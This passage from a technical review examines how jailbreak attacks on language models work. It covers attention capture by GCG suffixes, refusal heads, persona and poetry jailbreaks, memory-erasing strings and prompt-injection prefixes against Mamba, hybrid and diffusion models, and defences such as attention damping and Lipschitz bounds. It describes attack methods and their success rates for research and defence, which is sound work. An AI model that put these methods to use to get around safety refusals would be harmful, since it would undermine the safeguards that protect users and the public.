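They then used 30 harmful requests and averaged the scores over the upper half of the layers. They compared 100 GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text:

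- random characters or words
- unrelated facts
- formatting instructions
- insistent instructions to open with a greeting
- insistent instructions to comply

The GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds. Their dominance was also noticeably higher than that of added text that had high dominance on harmless requests. In successful attacks, the suffix scored high and the request scored very low. The scores of failed GCG attacks varied widely.

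Handwritten instructions insisting that the model comply are a known jailbreak, but they had much lower dominance than GCG suffixes. Extreme dominance therefore seems typical of optimized suffixes, not of jailbreaks in general.

### Dominance and universality

Some suffixes work on far more requests than others, and dominance might explain why. For each of 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged dominance over a set of harmful requests and compared that average with the suffix's universality. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the suffixes in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

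In layer 20 of Gemma2-2B the correlation was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. The first and last layers showed no correlation. The best layers, chosen using ten requests, gave similar values on twenty others, so the result isn't an artifact of how the layers were chosen. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 suffixes, the correlation reached 0.62 in layer 21, with a wider interval of 0.46 to 0.74.

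The dominance score depends only on the prompt, not on the model's response, so an attack's success can't produce high dominance. The correlation also held among attacks that the model refused. A universal suffix therefore has high dominance even on requests where it fails, so high dominance isn't enough to make an attack succeed.

A rank correlation of 0.55 means dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the ranking. The interval is probably too narrow, because many of the suffixes came from different steps of the same run and resemble one another.

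*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a different explanation. Of the properties it examined, the strongest predictor of whether a suffix will work on new prompts was how far the suffix pushes the model's vectors away from the refusal direction. For some models, it also mattered how closely the request's own vector lined up with that direction.

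Dominance reflects the size of what a suffix adds and this measure reflects its direction, but the two are related. By the insertion formula, a head's output changes by $\alpha(v-o)$, so a suffix with more weight $\alpha$ moves the output further toward its value $v$. Ben-Tov and colleagues found similar correlations when they used only the highest attention weights, and when they measured the contribution along a fixed direction that separates successful from failed attacks. Computing both dominance and the push away from refusal for the same suffixes would show whether either predicts universality once the other is known.

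### Damping the largest contributions

The best evidence that captured attention helps adversarial suffixes work comes from weakening it. Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at the contributions from tokens in the user's message to template tokens, across all heads and layers, and multiplied the 1% of contributions with the highest attention weights by 0.1. This method can be applied without knowing where the suffix is, or whether there is one. It excludes special tokens such as the beginning marker, so it doesn't weaken the usual attention sink.

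If a suffix contributes nine times as much as the request in some head, and the method damps all of the suffix's contributions there, the two end up contributing about equally.

They tested the method on 1,500 GCG prompts per model. They built this test set from 60% successful, 20% failed and 20% borderline attacks, so the 60% success rate before damping doesn't measure how often GCG works. To check for side effects, they used AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of an older model, and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

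| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | AlpacaEval before and after | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 65.6%, 63.4% | 56.7%, 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 35.2%, 34.2% | 57.5%, 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 54.3%, 52.7% | 67.3%, 66.7% |

As the attention-capture account predicts, changing 1% of the contributions stopped most of the attacks and lowered scores on ordinary tasks by at most about two points.

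However, Ben-Tov and colleagues did not damp an equally large set of other contributions, so it isn't clear how much of the effect depends on choosing those with the highest weights. They also tested only suffixes that GCG had found on the undamped model. The two accounts differ most on what would happen if an attacker searched again with the damping in place. If that search easily found new suffixes, capture would be only the most convenient of several ways for a suffix to work.

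### Attention to the request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention to the request instead of the suffix. They divided the attention the request receives during an attack by the attention it receives on its own. They tracked this ratio through GCG attacks on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. The ratio fell in all four models as the suffix improved. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3.

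If nothing else changed, the insertion formula would imply that the suffix had 20% of the attention at a ratio of 0.8 and 70% at a ratio of 0.3. The conversion is only rough, because the suffix also changes the query at the last template token.

Any added text lowers the ratio somewhat, and long text can lower it a lot. Hu and colleagues partly controlled for length in a second test, which replaced a growing share of the text in finished attacks with a placeholder. The attacks were GCG suffixes, automatically written templates, and long lists of example conversations. The more of the original text remained, the more attacks succeeded and the less attention the request received. With two existing defences that alter the prompt, fewer attacks succeeded and the request received more attention. This evidence is correlational, because replacing words in an attack removes their meaning as well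 as their effect on attention.

The paper's own defence changes attention directly. It sharpens attention within the prompt by dividing the scores by a number below 1 before the softmax. Dividing by 0.5, for example, turns weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This seems at odds with the damping result, because a suffix that already has the most attention gets even more.

The defence nevertheless lowered attack success on all four models and largely preserved the quality of ordinary replies. Hu and colleagues suggest two ways it can work. If attention concentrates on the request, the model detects the harm and refuses. If attention concentrates on the attack text, the model may attend too little to the request to give a relevant answer.

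One defence weakens the largest attention weights and the other strengthens them, yet both stop attacks. Perhaps a suffix found by search depends on a precise balance, with enough attention on the suffix to prevent a refusal and enough on the request for the model to answer it. In that case, almost any disturbance of attention would break the attack. This possibility makes the success of damping somewhat weaker evidence for capture, and makes it more important to run a new search against the damped model.

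### Successful attacks that leave attention on the request

An attack does not seem to need to capture the model's attention to succeed. When Eddoubi and colleagues placed adversarial strings before the request, most layers still attended mainly to the request in successful attacks. In several models, these strings worked about as well as strings optimized for placement after the request, as judged by GPT-4.

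| Model | Success with the string in front | Success with the string at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Each figure comes from 100 requests, so differences of a few points could be chance. Three of the models roughly fit the general smoothness account's prediction that position matters little after a new search. On Mistral, strings clearly work better at the end, while on Qwen they work somewhat better in front. The attention-capture account would need to explain why strings in front work so well when they receive so little attention in the later layers. They may act by changing the request's vectors in early layers, though the attention they received there didn't account for every case.

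Eddoubi and colleagues also averaged attention weights across heads, which can hide a few heads that attend mostly to the inserted string. If a string takes 90% of the attention in four heads and 5% in the other 28, the average is only about 16%. They measured attention from the words of the reply, whereas the experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues point to attention from the template tokens. They did not block or change anything, so their results can't show which attention mattered. Their result rules out a simple version of the attention-capture account, in which average attention on the inserted tokens indicates an attack's success, but it doesn't rule out capture in a few heads.

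In one experiment in *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026), attention to the system prompt fell by nearly half in a few layers of one model, but the model still refused almost every request.

### Heads that still register harm

Attention heads don't all respond to an attack in the same way. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how much each head contributes to refusal in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They traced the refusal direction in a middle layer back through the value and output matrices of the earlier heads, which gave each head its own direction and a score for how strongly it signals refusal on a given prompt. They then compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests inside successful attacks of several types, including GCG.

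About 20 heads in each model, most of them in the first four layers, signalled refusal for plain harmful requests but lost this signal under attack. A similar number, mainly in the middle layers, responded more strongly under attack. Many others hardly changed.

To test whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues took harmful requests without attack text and pushed the outputs of these heads away from refusal. The share of harmful replies rose from about zero to 99.5% in Llama-3-8B and 83.7% in Llama-2-7B. Eight heads were enough for most of the effect. When the same change was made to random heads, the shares were only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few heads is therefore sufficient to prevent refusal, though Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only in this way.

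To find which tokens cause the suppression, they also split each head's score into contributions from the request and from the attack text. The request contributed about the same to the suppressed heads as to the others. The attack text contributed about −1.5 to the suppressed heads and +1.5 to the others, in units of each head's standard deviation on harmless requests.

Attacks seem to do more than capture attention that would otherwise go to the request. The attack text also seems to push the model away from refusal through some heads and towards it through others. If attacks worked only by drawing attention away from the request, the text's own contribution would be roughly zero. Attention to an attack token can therefore help or hurt the attacker, depending on what information the head extracts from that token.

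The harm signal survives in the middle layers, but the attack weakens it. Averaged over the heads in those layers, it was about 44% weaker than for the plain request in Llama-2-7B and 28% weaker in Llama-3-8B. The remaining signal was still useful. A detector that only reads such signals from Llama-3-8B recognized harmful prompts with an average score of 0.888 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.880 scored by WildGuard, a model trained for that purpose.

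In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe harmfulness and refusal as two separate directions in the residual stream, which would explain how a model can register harm and still comply. They tested three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the model to play a persona left the harmfulness signal in place but suppressed refusal. Rewording the request did the opposite, and disguising it as code suppressed both. The harmfulness signal came back while the model was writing its reply, most clearly for the first two attacks, but by then it no longer stopped the reply.

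Chua and colleagues did not test optimized suffixes, but these do not change any information about harm that the model has encoded at the request's own tokens. A suffix can only keep this information from reaching the template tokens, or outweigh it there. This may help explain the older finding that suffixes hardly change a model's representation of harmfulness.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found a similar opposition between heads in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a jailbreak that needs no optimized string. They used a form of patching to find the heads that mattered most, then set the output of each to zero. Removing some of these heads, which they call safety heads, made attacks more successful. Removing others made attacks less successful, and they call these continuation heads because they seem to drive the model to continue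 the text it has been given. On one standard set of harmful requests, amplifying three safety heads in Llama-2-7B lowered attack success from 16.0% to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. A suffix could make an attack succeed by drawing the attention of safety heads away from the request, but it could also do so by stimulating continuation heads, which would not require drawing attention away from the request.

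### Jailbreaks written in ordinary language

Some jailbreaks leave little trace in attention. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite about 1,200 harmful requests as poems and gave both versions to Qwen3-14B. The share of unsafe replies rose from 10.4% for prose to 46.9% for poetry.

The researchers then summarized the model's attention to each prompt in 72 numbers, which measured how much attention went to different kinds of words in different layers and at different stages of the reply. A simple classifier using these numbers was 98.5% accurate at telling whether a prompt was a poem. It correctly predicted whether the reply would be unsafe only about two thirds of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

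The summary keeps only the highest weight from any head, so it may miss changes in a few important heads. Sorokoletova and colleagues also note that researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour at all. Still, capture looks like a poor explanation for this kind of attack. In their tests of individual poetic devices, replacing openly dangerous words with milder or metaphorical ones mattered most. The model then seems to parse the request well enough to answer it without classifying it as one to refuse.

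### Cause, part or by-product

Capture could be a by-product of the search. A suffix can affect the template tokens only through attention, so GCG would tend to select strings that receive a lot of attention, whatever the underlying weakness. High dominance in the successful strings is therefore expected under both accounts.

The damping experiment counts against capture being only a by-product, because weakening the largest contributions stopped most attacks. But those contributions depend on both the suffix's share of the attention and the content it adds. One could separate the two by setting the suffix's values to zero while keeping its attention weights unchanged. If the attack still worked, drawing attention away from the request would be enough, but if it failed, the content would matter too, as the head-level results of Yin and colleagues suggest.

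For now, attention capture is best seen as one part of how GCG suffixes work, and probably an important one. The suffix weakens the request's influence on the template tokens and adds content that works against refusal. Other attacks achieve the same result while capturing much less attention, or by changing how the request reads. This is consistent with refusals depending on a fairly fragile signal that attackers can disrupt in several ways.

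All of these experiments need access to a model's internal vectors, so they use open models, mostly small ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly with a two-billion-parameter model, and the other studies of attention during attacks used models of at most 14 billion. Yin and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a 70-billion-parameter model, but too few attacks succeeded for more than a supplementary check. Even in the smaller models, only 176 and 378 of their roughly 10,000 attack prompts made the model comply with a request it refused without the attack.

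Frontier models are much larger, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning puts hundreds or thousands of tokens between the template tokens and the final reply, so the harm signal that returns during writing would have more time to take effect. A mechanism that depends on a few template tokens may matter less in these models.

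## Inserted tokens in language models without full attention

The attention-capture account predicts that attacks become much harder in a model without attention, while the general smoothness account predicts little change. Several language models use other kinds of layers in place of some or all attention layers. Researchers have attacked a few of these models, more often to make them forget something than to make them stop refusing requests.

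### A memory that every token rewrites

A state space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, which it updates at each token. Mamba, the best-known design, has a separate memory in every layer. For a single number $h$ in that memory, the update is

$$h_t=a_t\,h_{t-1}+b_t\,x_t,\qquad a_t=e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input from the current token and $\lambda$ is a positive constant learned in training. The layer computes the step size $\Delta_t$, a positive number, from the token's vector. When $\Delta_t$ is close to zero, $a_t$ is close to 1 and the memory hardly changes, but when $\Delta_t$ is large, the layer replaces most of the old memory with the new token.

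In the simplest case, $b_t=1-a_t$, and the update has the same form as the insertion formula for attention, with $1-a_t$ as the new token's weight. But the effects of several inserted tokens combine differently. If each token keeps a tenth of the memory, three of them leave $0.1^3$, or a thousandth. In attention, a token leaves a tenth of the weight to the existing tokens if its exponentiated score is nine times the sum of theirs. Inserting $k$ such tokens leaves $1/(1+9k)$, so three leave $1/28$.

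| Inserted tokens | Share of the old memory left | Share of attention left for the old tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.8% |

The memory calculation doesn't depend on the length of the earlier text. In the first layer, a token that erases the memory after ten words would erase just as much of it after ten thousand. In attention, by contrast, the capture threshold rises slowly with context length.

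Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, prove that if every token in some set shrinks the old memory by at least a fixed factor, a long enough string of those tokens leaves less of the old memory than the last token writes. They also searched for six-token strings that have this effect in Mamba's first layer. With the best string, the memory after a text plus the string had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the memory after the string alone, so its direction was almost the same with or without the text.

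A real layer has many such numbers. Those with a small $\lambda$ fade slowly, so a string has to produce large step sizes to erase them too. Mamba-2, a later version, uses one factor for a whole group of numbers, called a head. One token can therefore erase a whole head, but an attacker needs tokens that do this in many heads.

Step sizes at a few tokens can determine what information a trained model retains. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name, followed by a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Raising the step sizes only at the roughly ten tokens of the correct number brought accuracy close to 100%, and lowering them brought it close to zero. In the unmodified models, it took nearly ten layers for a token's vector to show clearly whether the token belonged to the correct entry, and several more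 for the step sizes to reflect this. Early layers therefore retain or discard information before its relevance is clear, which presumably also makes it hard for them to filter out an attacker's string. However, Yarden and colleagues changed the step sizes directly, whereas an attacker would have to find tokens that produce the desired step sizes.

### What a model can still recover

A transformer stores the key and value of every earlier token in every layer. If a suffix captures a head's attention at one position, another head at that position or a later position with a different query can still attend to the original request. A Mamba layer keeps no such record, so once information is lost from its memory, later positions cannot recover it from that layer, although the memories of other layers may still hold it.

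*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) draws the same contrast and reports that optimized text lowered the largest keep factor $a_t$ from 0.98 to 0.32, while accuracy fell by 42 to 53 percentage points on tasks that included recall, mathematics and programming. After ten tokens, a factor of 0.98 leaves 82% of the memory, while a factor of 0.32 leaves about 0.001%. Bonetto compares this to a denial-of-service attack, because the model keeps running but loses abilities, and distinguishes it from attacks that aim to elicit forbidden content.

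The distinction matters because a jailbreak works only if the model retains the request. A suffix that erased the whole memory would remove the harmful request along with the reason to refuse it. Erasure would help an attacker more if the inserted string came before the request but after the text to be forgotten, such as safety instructions, which often come first.

### A benchmark for forgetting

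Le Mercier and colleagues built a test called RoBench-25 from 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers, with one true and one false statement about each. The model reads a target abstract, then an inserted string, then six other abstracts, and has to judge the statements about the first. Guessing gives 50%, so they rescale accuracy to

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\text{accuracy}-0.5}{0.5}\right),$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. They used seven strings written in ordinary language, most of which claim that the earlier text is gone or should be ignored.

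| Model | Attention layers | Score with no string | Average over seven strings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | None | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017–0.200 |
| Pythia-2.8b | All | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004–0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | All | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | One in eight | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992–1.000 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | None | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058–0.267 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 6, with 23 Mamba-2 layers | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683–1.000 |

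The last two models also got a reminder to remember the target abstract.

Mamba's average score fell by 62%, which corresponds to a drop in raw accuracy from about 62% to 55%. Across four versions of the prompt, five of the seven strings lowered accuracy significantly, by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by less than 2.

In a separate search, inserting a statement that the content had been deleted lowered Mamba's score by 7.5 points, and inserting a matching statement that the content had been kept lowered it by 5.4. Mamba is therefore not simply following an instruction to forget. Both statements imitated a finished answer, and that format seems to cause most of the drop.

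Erasing the first layer's memory isn't enough to cause the failure. Most strings that a search had optimized to erase it did less harm on the benchmark than the plain ones. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore point to the middle layers, where the size of one layer's output just after the string correlated at −0.97 with the benchmark score. However, the published numbers give that figure only if one string scores 0, which the paper elsewhere attributes to an error in reading the model's answers. With the corrected score, the correlation is about −0.1, and without that string it is about −0.94, based on just seven conditions. A search that maximized the size of this output found a string more harmful than six of the seven plain ones, so the middle layers may well matter, but their output size predicts failure less reliably than the reported correlation implies.

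Mamba-2 responded unevenly to the seven strings, and its average rose. A search guided by another language model then tried 95 strings and found 37 that reduced the score to zero. However, Mamba-2's accuracy was already low without any string, at about 56% on 240 questions. With that many questions, chance alone shifts accuracy by about three points either way. Picking the worst of many strings also exaggerates the drop.

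### Whether the comparison isolates attention

Pythia is a close control for Mamba because it has the same size and training data, but its accuracy with no string is about 52%. That is near guessing, so a string can't lower it much. SmolLM3 avoids this problem, and no string affected it much. But it is newer than the tested Mamba and, unlike it, has learned to follow instructions, so its better training could explain its resistance. A perfect score can also hide damage, because if the task is very easy for SmolLM3, a string could weaken its recall considerably without changing any answers.

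Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say they know of no Mamba of comparable size with such instruction training. Larger ones exist, including Codestral-Mamba, which Yarden and colleagues used. Testing one against a transformer of equal ability would be much more informative.

The results for hybrid models are also inconclusive. Jamba, with 52 billion parameters, resisted all the plain strings, which fits the idea that a few attention layers can recover what the other layers have lost. But one optimized string, which contained a special end-of-text token, reduced its score to zero. The same string also reduced the scores of Mamba and the transformer Pythia to zero, so this failure doesn't depend on a recurrent memory. Three instruction-trained transformers resisted it. Nemotron, which has a larger share of attention layers, kept a score of 0.958 when given the same special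 token, and only one plain string clearly lowered its score.

Le Mercier and colleagues consider another test, which uses prompt injection, better evidence of a weakness specific to Jamba. In a prompt injection, the text a model is given to process contains instructions for a different task, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them. The researchers compared plain injected instructions with versions preceded by a prefix, measuring success on a scale from 0 to 1.

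| Model | Injected instruction alone | After a fake completed answer | After all prefixes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 0.490 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.403 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.165 |

The combined prefix raised the attack's success most on Jamba but lowered it on the larger Llama. The drop occurred because the prefix includes an instruction to ignore earlier text, which also lowered success on that model when used alone. The fake answer alone multiplied success by about 1.46 on both models. Since Llama is a pure transformer, overwritten memory isn't needed to explain the result on Jamba.

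### Jailbreaks on a model with no attention

Refusal seems to work in much the same way in models without attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure state space model. They took the refusal direction from a transformer, Llama-3.1-8B, and rotated it to fit Falcon-Mamba's vectors. Removing the rotated direction made Falcon-Mamba answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, while removing a random direction had much less effect. The effect was weaker in RWKV-6, another recurrent model. In Zamba2, a hybrid, it was strong at the outputs of the Mamba layers and weaker at those of the attention layers.

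A model without attention can still be easy to jailbreak. Without a defence, an optimized suffix succeeded on 15 of 100 prompts in Falcon-Mamba. Prefix injection, which uses ordinary language to get the model to begin its reply by agreeing, succeeded 98% of the time.

The low rate for suffixes is only weak support for the attention-capture account, because Eddoubi and colleagues found an even lower rate, 11%, in a transformer. With 100 prompts, the true rate for Falcon-Mamba could also be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. Searches may also fail only because they are harder to run through a long chain of memory updates.

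Bosco and Srinivasan also optimized suffixes against their defence, which uses a detector for harmful prompts. In Falcon-Mamba the detector still caught all 100 prompts, while the same kind of attack weakened a transformer's detector. This is the closest test so far to a new search on both architectures, and it somewhat supports the attention-capture account. But the two models also differ in training, and evading a detector is a different task from preventing a refusal.

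### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models still use attention, but they generate text in a different order. They start with a reply made of blanks and fill it in over many rounds, using the words on both sides of each blank. They have no causal mask, so the tokens of the request can attend to a suffix that follows them. A suffix can therefore influence the reply through more routes than in an ordinary chat model, and attention capture alone gives no reason to expect it to work less well.

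In *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four language models without full attention on two standard sets of harmful requests, with and without the GCG attack.

| Model | HarmBench, no attack | HarmBench, GCG | JailbreakBench, no attack | JailbreakBench, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 17.7% | 24.3% | 11% | 27% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 16.7% | 28.3% | 5% | 21% |
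| Dream-7B | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0% | 3% |
| MMaDA-8B | 29.0% | 38.5% | 57% | 32% |

In most cases the suffix raised the share of harmful replies by 3 to 16 percentage points, but on MMaDA it lowered the share on one set by 25 points.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, found a similar rate of 16% on LLaDA-1.5, and cite another study's figure of about 50% for Llama-3-8B. They noticed that words of agreement often appeared in early rounds and were later replaced by a refusal. An ordinary chat model can't revise its opening words, so repeated revision could explain the resistance without any difference in attention.

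GCG may also be poorly suited to diffusion models, because it needs to know how likely a given reply is, which an ordinary model computes exactly and a diffusion model can only estimate from random samples. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM*, show ten altered versions of one prompt, and the only one that worked ranked third worst by this estimate. Their suffixes mostly failed, but their searches were short and covered just 50 prompts. When Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, adapted GCG to LLaDA, it succeeded 33% of the time when aimed at the first words of the reply and 2% when aimed at words around the thirtieth position. Because success depends so much on the target, a low success rate with an unadapted attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

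### Capture without attention

Prefix injection works on Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, so attention cannot be the only reason language models are open to jailbreaks. This result is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that optimized suffixes work largely by capturing attention, because jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as prefix injection, already seemed to rely less on capturing attention.

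The work on Mamba also suggests that, even in a model without attention, a few tokens can overwrite what the model has stored from the rest of a text, through large step sizes instead of high attention scores. If suffixes work on recurrent models in this way, replacing attention will change the mechanism without removing the problem. So far, though, the evidence for overwriting comes from forgetting tests, and nobody has shown that a successful jailbreak suffix on a recurrent model relies on it.

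A hybrid model would allow a cleaner test than two separately trained models, because the training data and refusal training would be the same throughout. After finding a working suffix for Zamba2, researchers could block attention to it while leaving the recurrent layers alone. They could then leave attention intact and set the suffix tokens' step sizes to zero, so that those tokens write nothing to memory. Repeating the search under each condition would show whether an attacker can succeed through only one of the two routes.

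## Whether bounding the Lipschitz constant makes transformers robust

The two accounts differ on whether a smaller Lipschitz constant is enough to protect a transformer, or whether the model must also limit how much attention an inserted token can receive. Several groups have designed or trained transformers with bounded Lipschitz constants, and their results are a partial test of this question.

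A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a classifier robust. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, repeat an observation from earlier work that dividing any classifier's outputs by its Lipschitz constant gives a classifier with a constant of 1. The new classifier makes the same predictions and is vulnerable to the same attacks, because its margins shrink by the same factor as the constant.

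### What the methods limit

*LipsFormer* changes more of the transformer than L2 self-attention does. It scores tokens by the cosine between query and key, replaces layer normalization with a step that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and multiplies each layer's contribution to the residual stream by a small learned weight.

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so a tiny change to a very short vector can reverse its direction and flip the sign of the score. *LipsFormer* avoids this in theory by adding a small constant $\varepsilon$, but Newhouse and colleagues point out that its official code sets $\varepsilon$ to zero, which may leave it without a finite bound. Their own version uses $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, which puts a factor of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon=1{,}000$ into the bound for every attention layer.

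This version multiplies the cosine by 12, so every score lies between −12 and 12. That range is wide enough for one inserted token to receive most of the attention. If 1,000 existing tokens have scores of 0, an inserted token with a score of 12 gets 99.4% of the attention. With 100,000 existing tokens, it still gets 62%.

The simplest version of JaSMin, the training penalty by Yudin and colleagues, finds the position in each head where their upper bound on the softmax's steepness is highest and lowers the bound there. The bound falls below 0.09 only if the largest attention weight is below 0.1 or above 0.9. A head that puts almost all its attention on one token therefore satisfies the penalty as well as a head that spreads its attention evenly.

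A second version of JaSMin compares the largest weight with the $k$-th largest, and the penalty is lowest when the top $k$ weights are equal. With $k=10$, no single token could then have more than a tenth of the attention, although ten inserted tokens could still share all of it. This version doesn't work directly with a causal mask, because the first few positions have fewer than $k$ tokens to attend to and the penalty there has no upper limit.

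*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* builds attention as a gradient step. Each layer moves a token's vector $x$ a short way down the slope of a function that depends on the other tokens' vectors $y_j$:

$$x'=x-\eta\sum_j w_j\,Ay_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{x\cdot Ay_j}}{\sum_m e^{x\cdot Ay_m}} .$$

The derivative of the weighted average is the covariance of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention weights. A covariance of the same kind makes ordinary attention steep, but this layer's derivative is the identity minus $\eta$ times the covariance, where $\eta$ is a small step size. If no $Ay_j$ is longer than $M$, the eigenvalues of the covariance lie between 0 and $M^2$. If $\eta$ is also at most $2/M^2$, the eigenvalues of the layer's derivative lie between −1 and 1. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in $x$ when the other tokens are fixed, regardless of how many other tokens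 there are.

This design also limits the effect of insertions. An inserted token still takes attention weight according to the insertion formula, but it can shift the output by at most $\eta\cdot 2M$, which is at most $4/M$. High scores require a large $M$, and a large $M$ requires short steps. If the vectors $x$ have length at most $R$, a token with a score of 10 can shift the output by at most $0.4R$. Ordinary attention can have both high scores and large outputs.

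The gradient-step design is so far only theoretical. The paper proves that transformers built this way can approximate any function that outputs a single number and obeys the same Lipschitz limits, but it doesn't train or attack one. According to the paper, the quantity $M$, which sets the allowed step size, may also be hard to estimate in practice.

### Composing a bound across layers

After every training step, Newhouse and colleagues shrink any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen maximum. They measure a change to the input by the token vector that changes most, taking the root mean square of the changes in its entries.

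Residual connections make it hard to get a small Lipschitz bound for the whole model by limiting each layer. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. Adding a layer's output to its input can therefore double the constant even if the layer's own constant is 1, and 24 such additions would allow a constant of $2^{24}$, or about 17 million.

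The modified transformer takes a weighted average instead. With $N=24$ residual connections, each one keeps $23/24$ of the old vector and adds $1/24$ of the layer's output. If the model's constant is $L$ up to that point and the layer's is $L_f$, the new constant is at most

$$L\left(1-\frac1N+\frac{L_f}{N}\right).$$

If every layer has a constant of 1, the total stays at 1.

To bound attention without layer normalization, which they removed, the researchers calculate how large the vectors can get at each layer, starting from embeddings with a root mean square of at most 1. They also divide the dot product of query and key by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$. The constant of attention, as a function of its queries, keys and values, is then at most

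$$\max\bigl(1,\ \lVert v\rVert\max(\lVert q\rVert,\lVert k\rVert)\bigr),$$

where the norms are the largest root mean squares of any value, query and key. If all of these are at most 1, so is the constant.

Such small queries and keys also keep every score between −1 and 1. One token inserted among 1,000 can then get at most 0.7% of the attention, so such a transformer would be a good test of the attention-capture account. The same maximum applies to useful tokens, which may be one reason the model predicts text poorly.

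The bound grows very quickly once the weights are larger. If every matrix has a norm of 16, a feed-forward layer can have a constant of 256, which the residual connection turns into a factor of about 12. Twelve such layers multiply the bound by roughly $10^{13}$. Attention contributes much more, because its constant contains the size of the values times the size of the queries or keys. This constant therefore grows with the square of the vectors' largest possible size, which increases from layer to layer.

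### Accuracy at a small bound

On web text, Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters and measured how often they predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest internal number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| *LipsFormer*, retrained | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
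| Weight norms up to 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 has a perplexity of about 156, compared with 27 for the ordinary transformer. Matching the ordinary transformer required a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text.

Results were better on a much smaller task, predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works. A three-layer transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of characters correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, though the researchers note that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

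The bound of $10^{264}$ is a poor guide to how steep that model really is. The researchers regard it as probably loose, and the model's activations stayed far below those of the ordinary transformer on the text they checked. The model could be quite smooth on real text, but a guarantee can rely only on a proven bound.

Even a Lipschitz bound of 10 guarantees very little. It limits the root mean square change over the whole vocabulary, roughly 50,000 logits, but an attacker needs to change only two of them. If the most likely token leads by 5, moving two logits by 2.5 each is enough to erase the lead, and that is a root mean square change of only 0.016. Dividing by 10 shows that the prediction is guaranteed to hold only for input changes smaller than 0.0016. The embeddings have a root mean square of about 1, so two unrelated tokens are about 1.4 apart, and the guarantee doesn't cover replacing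 even one word.

Part of the problem is training. Brau and colleagues explain that networks designed for certification usually train with a loss function that enlarges their margins, while the text models in these experiments otherwise followed a standard recipe. Errors in computing the constant can also make a guarantee unsound. Stopping the usual method early underestimates a matrix's norm, which makes the guaranteed radius too large. In the runs that used this method, the weight norms exceeded their intended maximum by around 10%.

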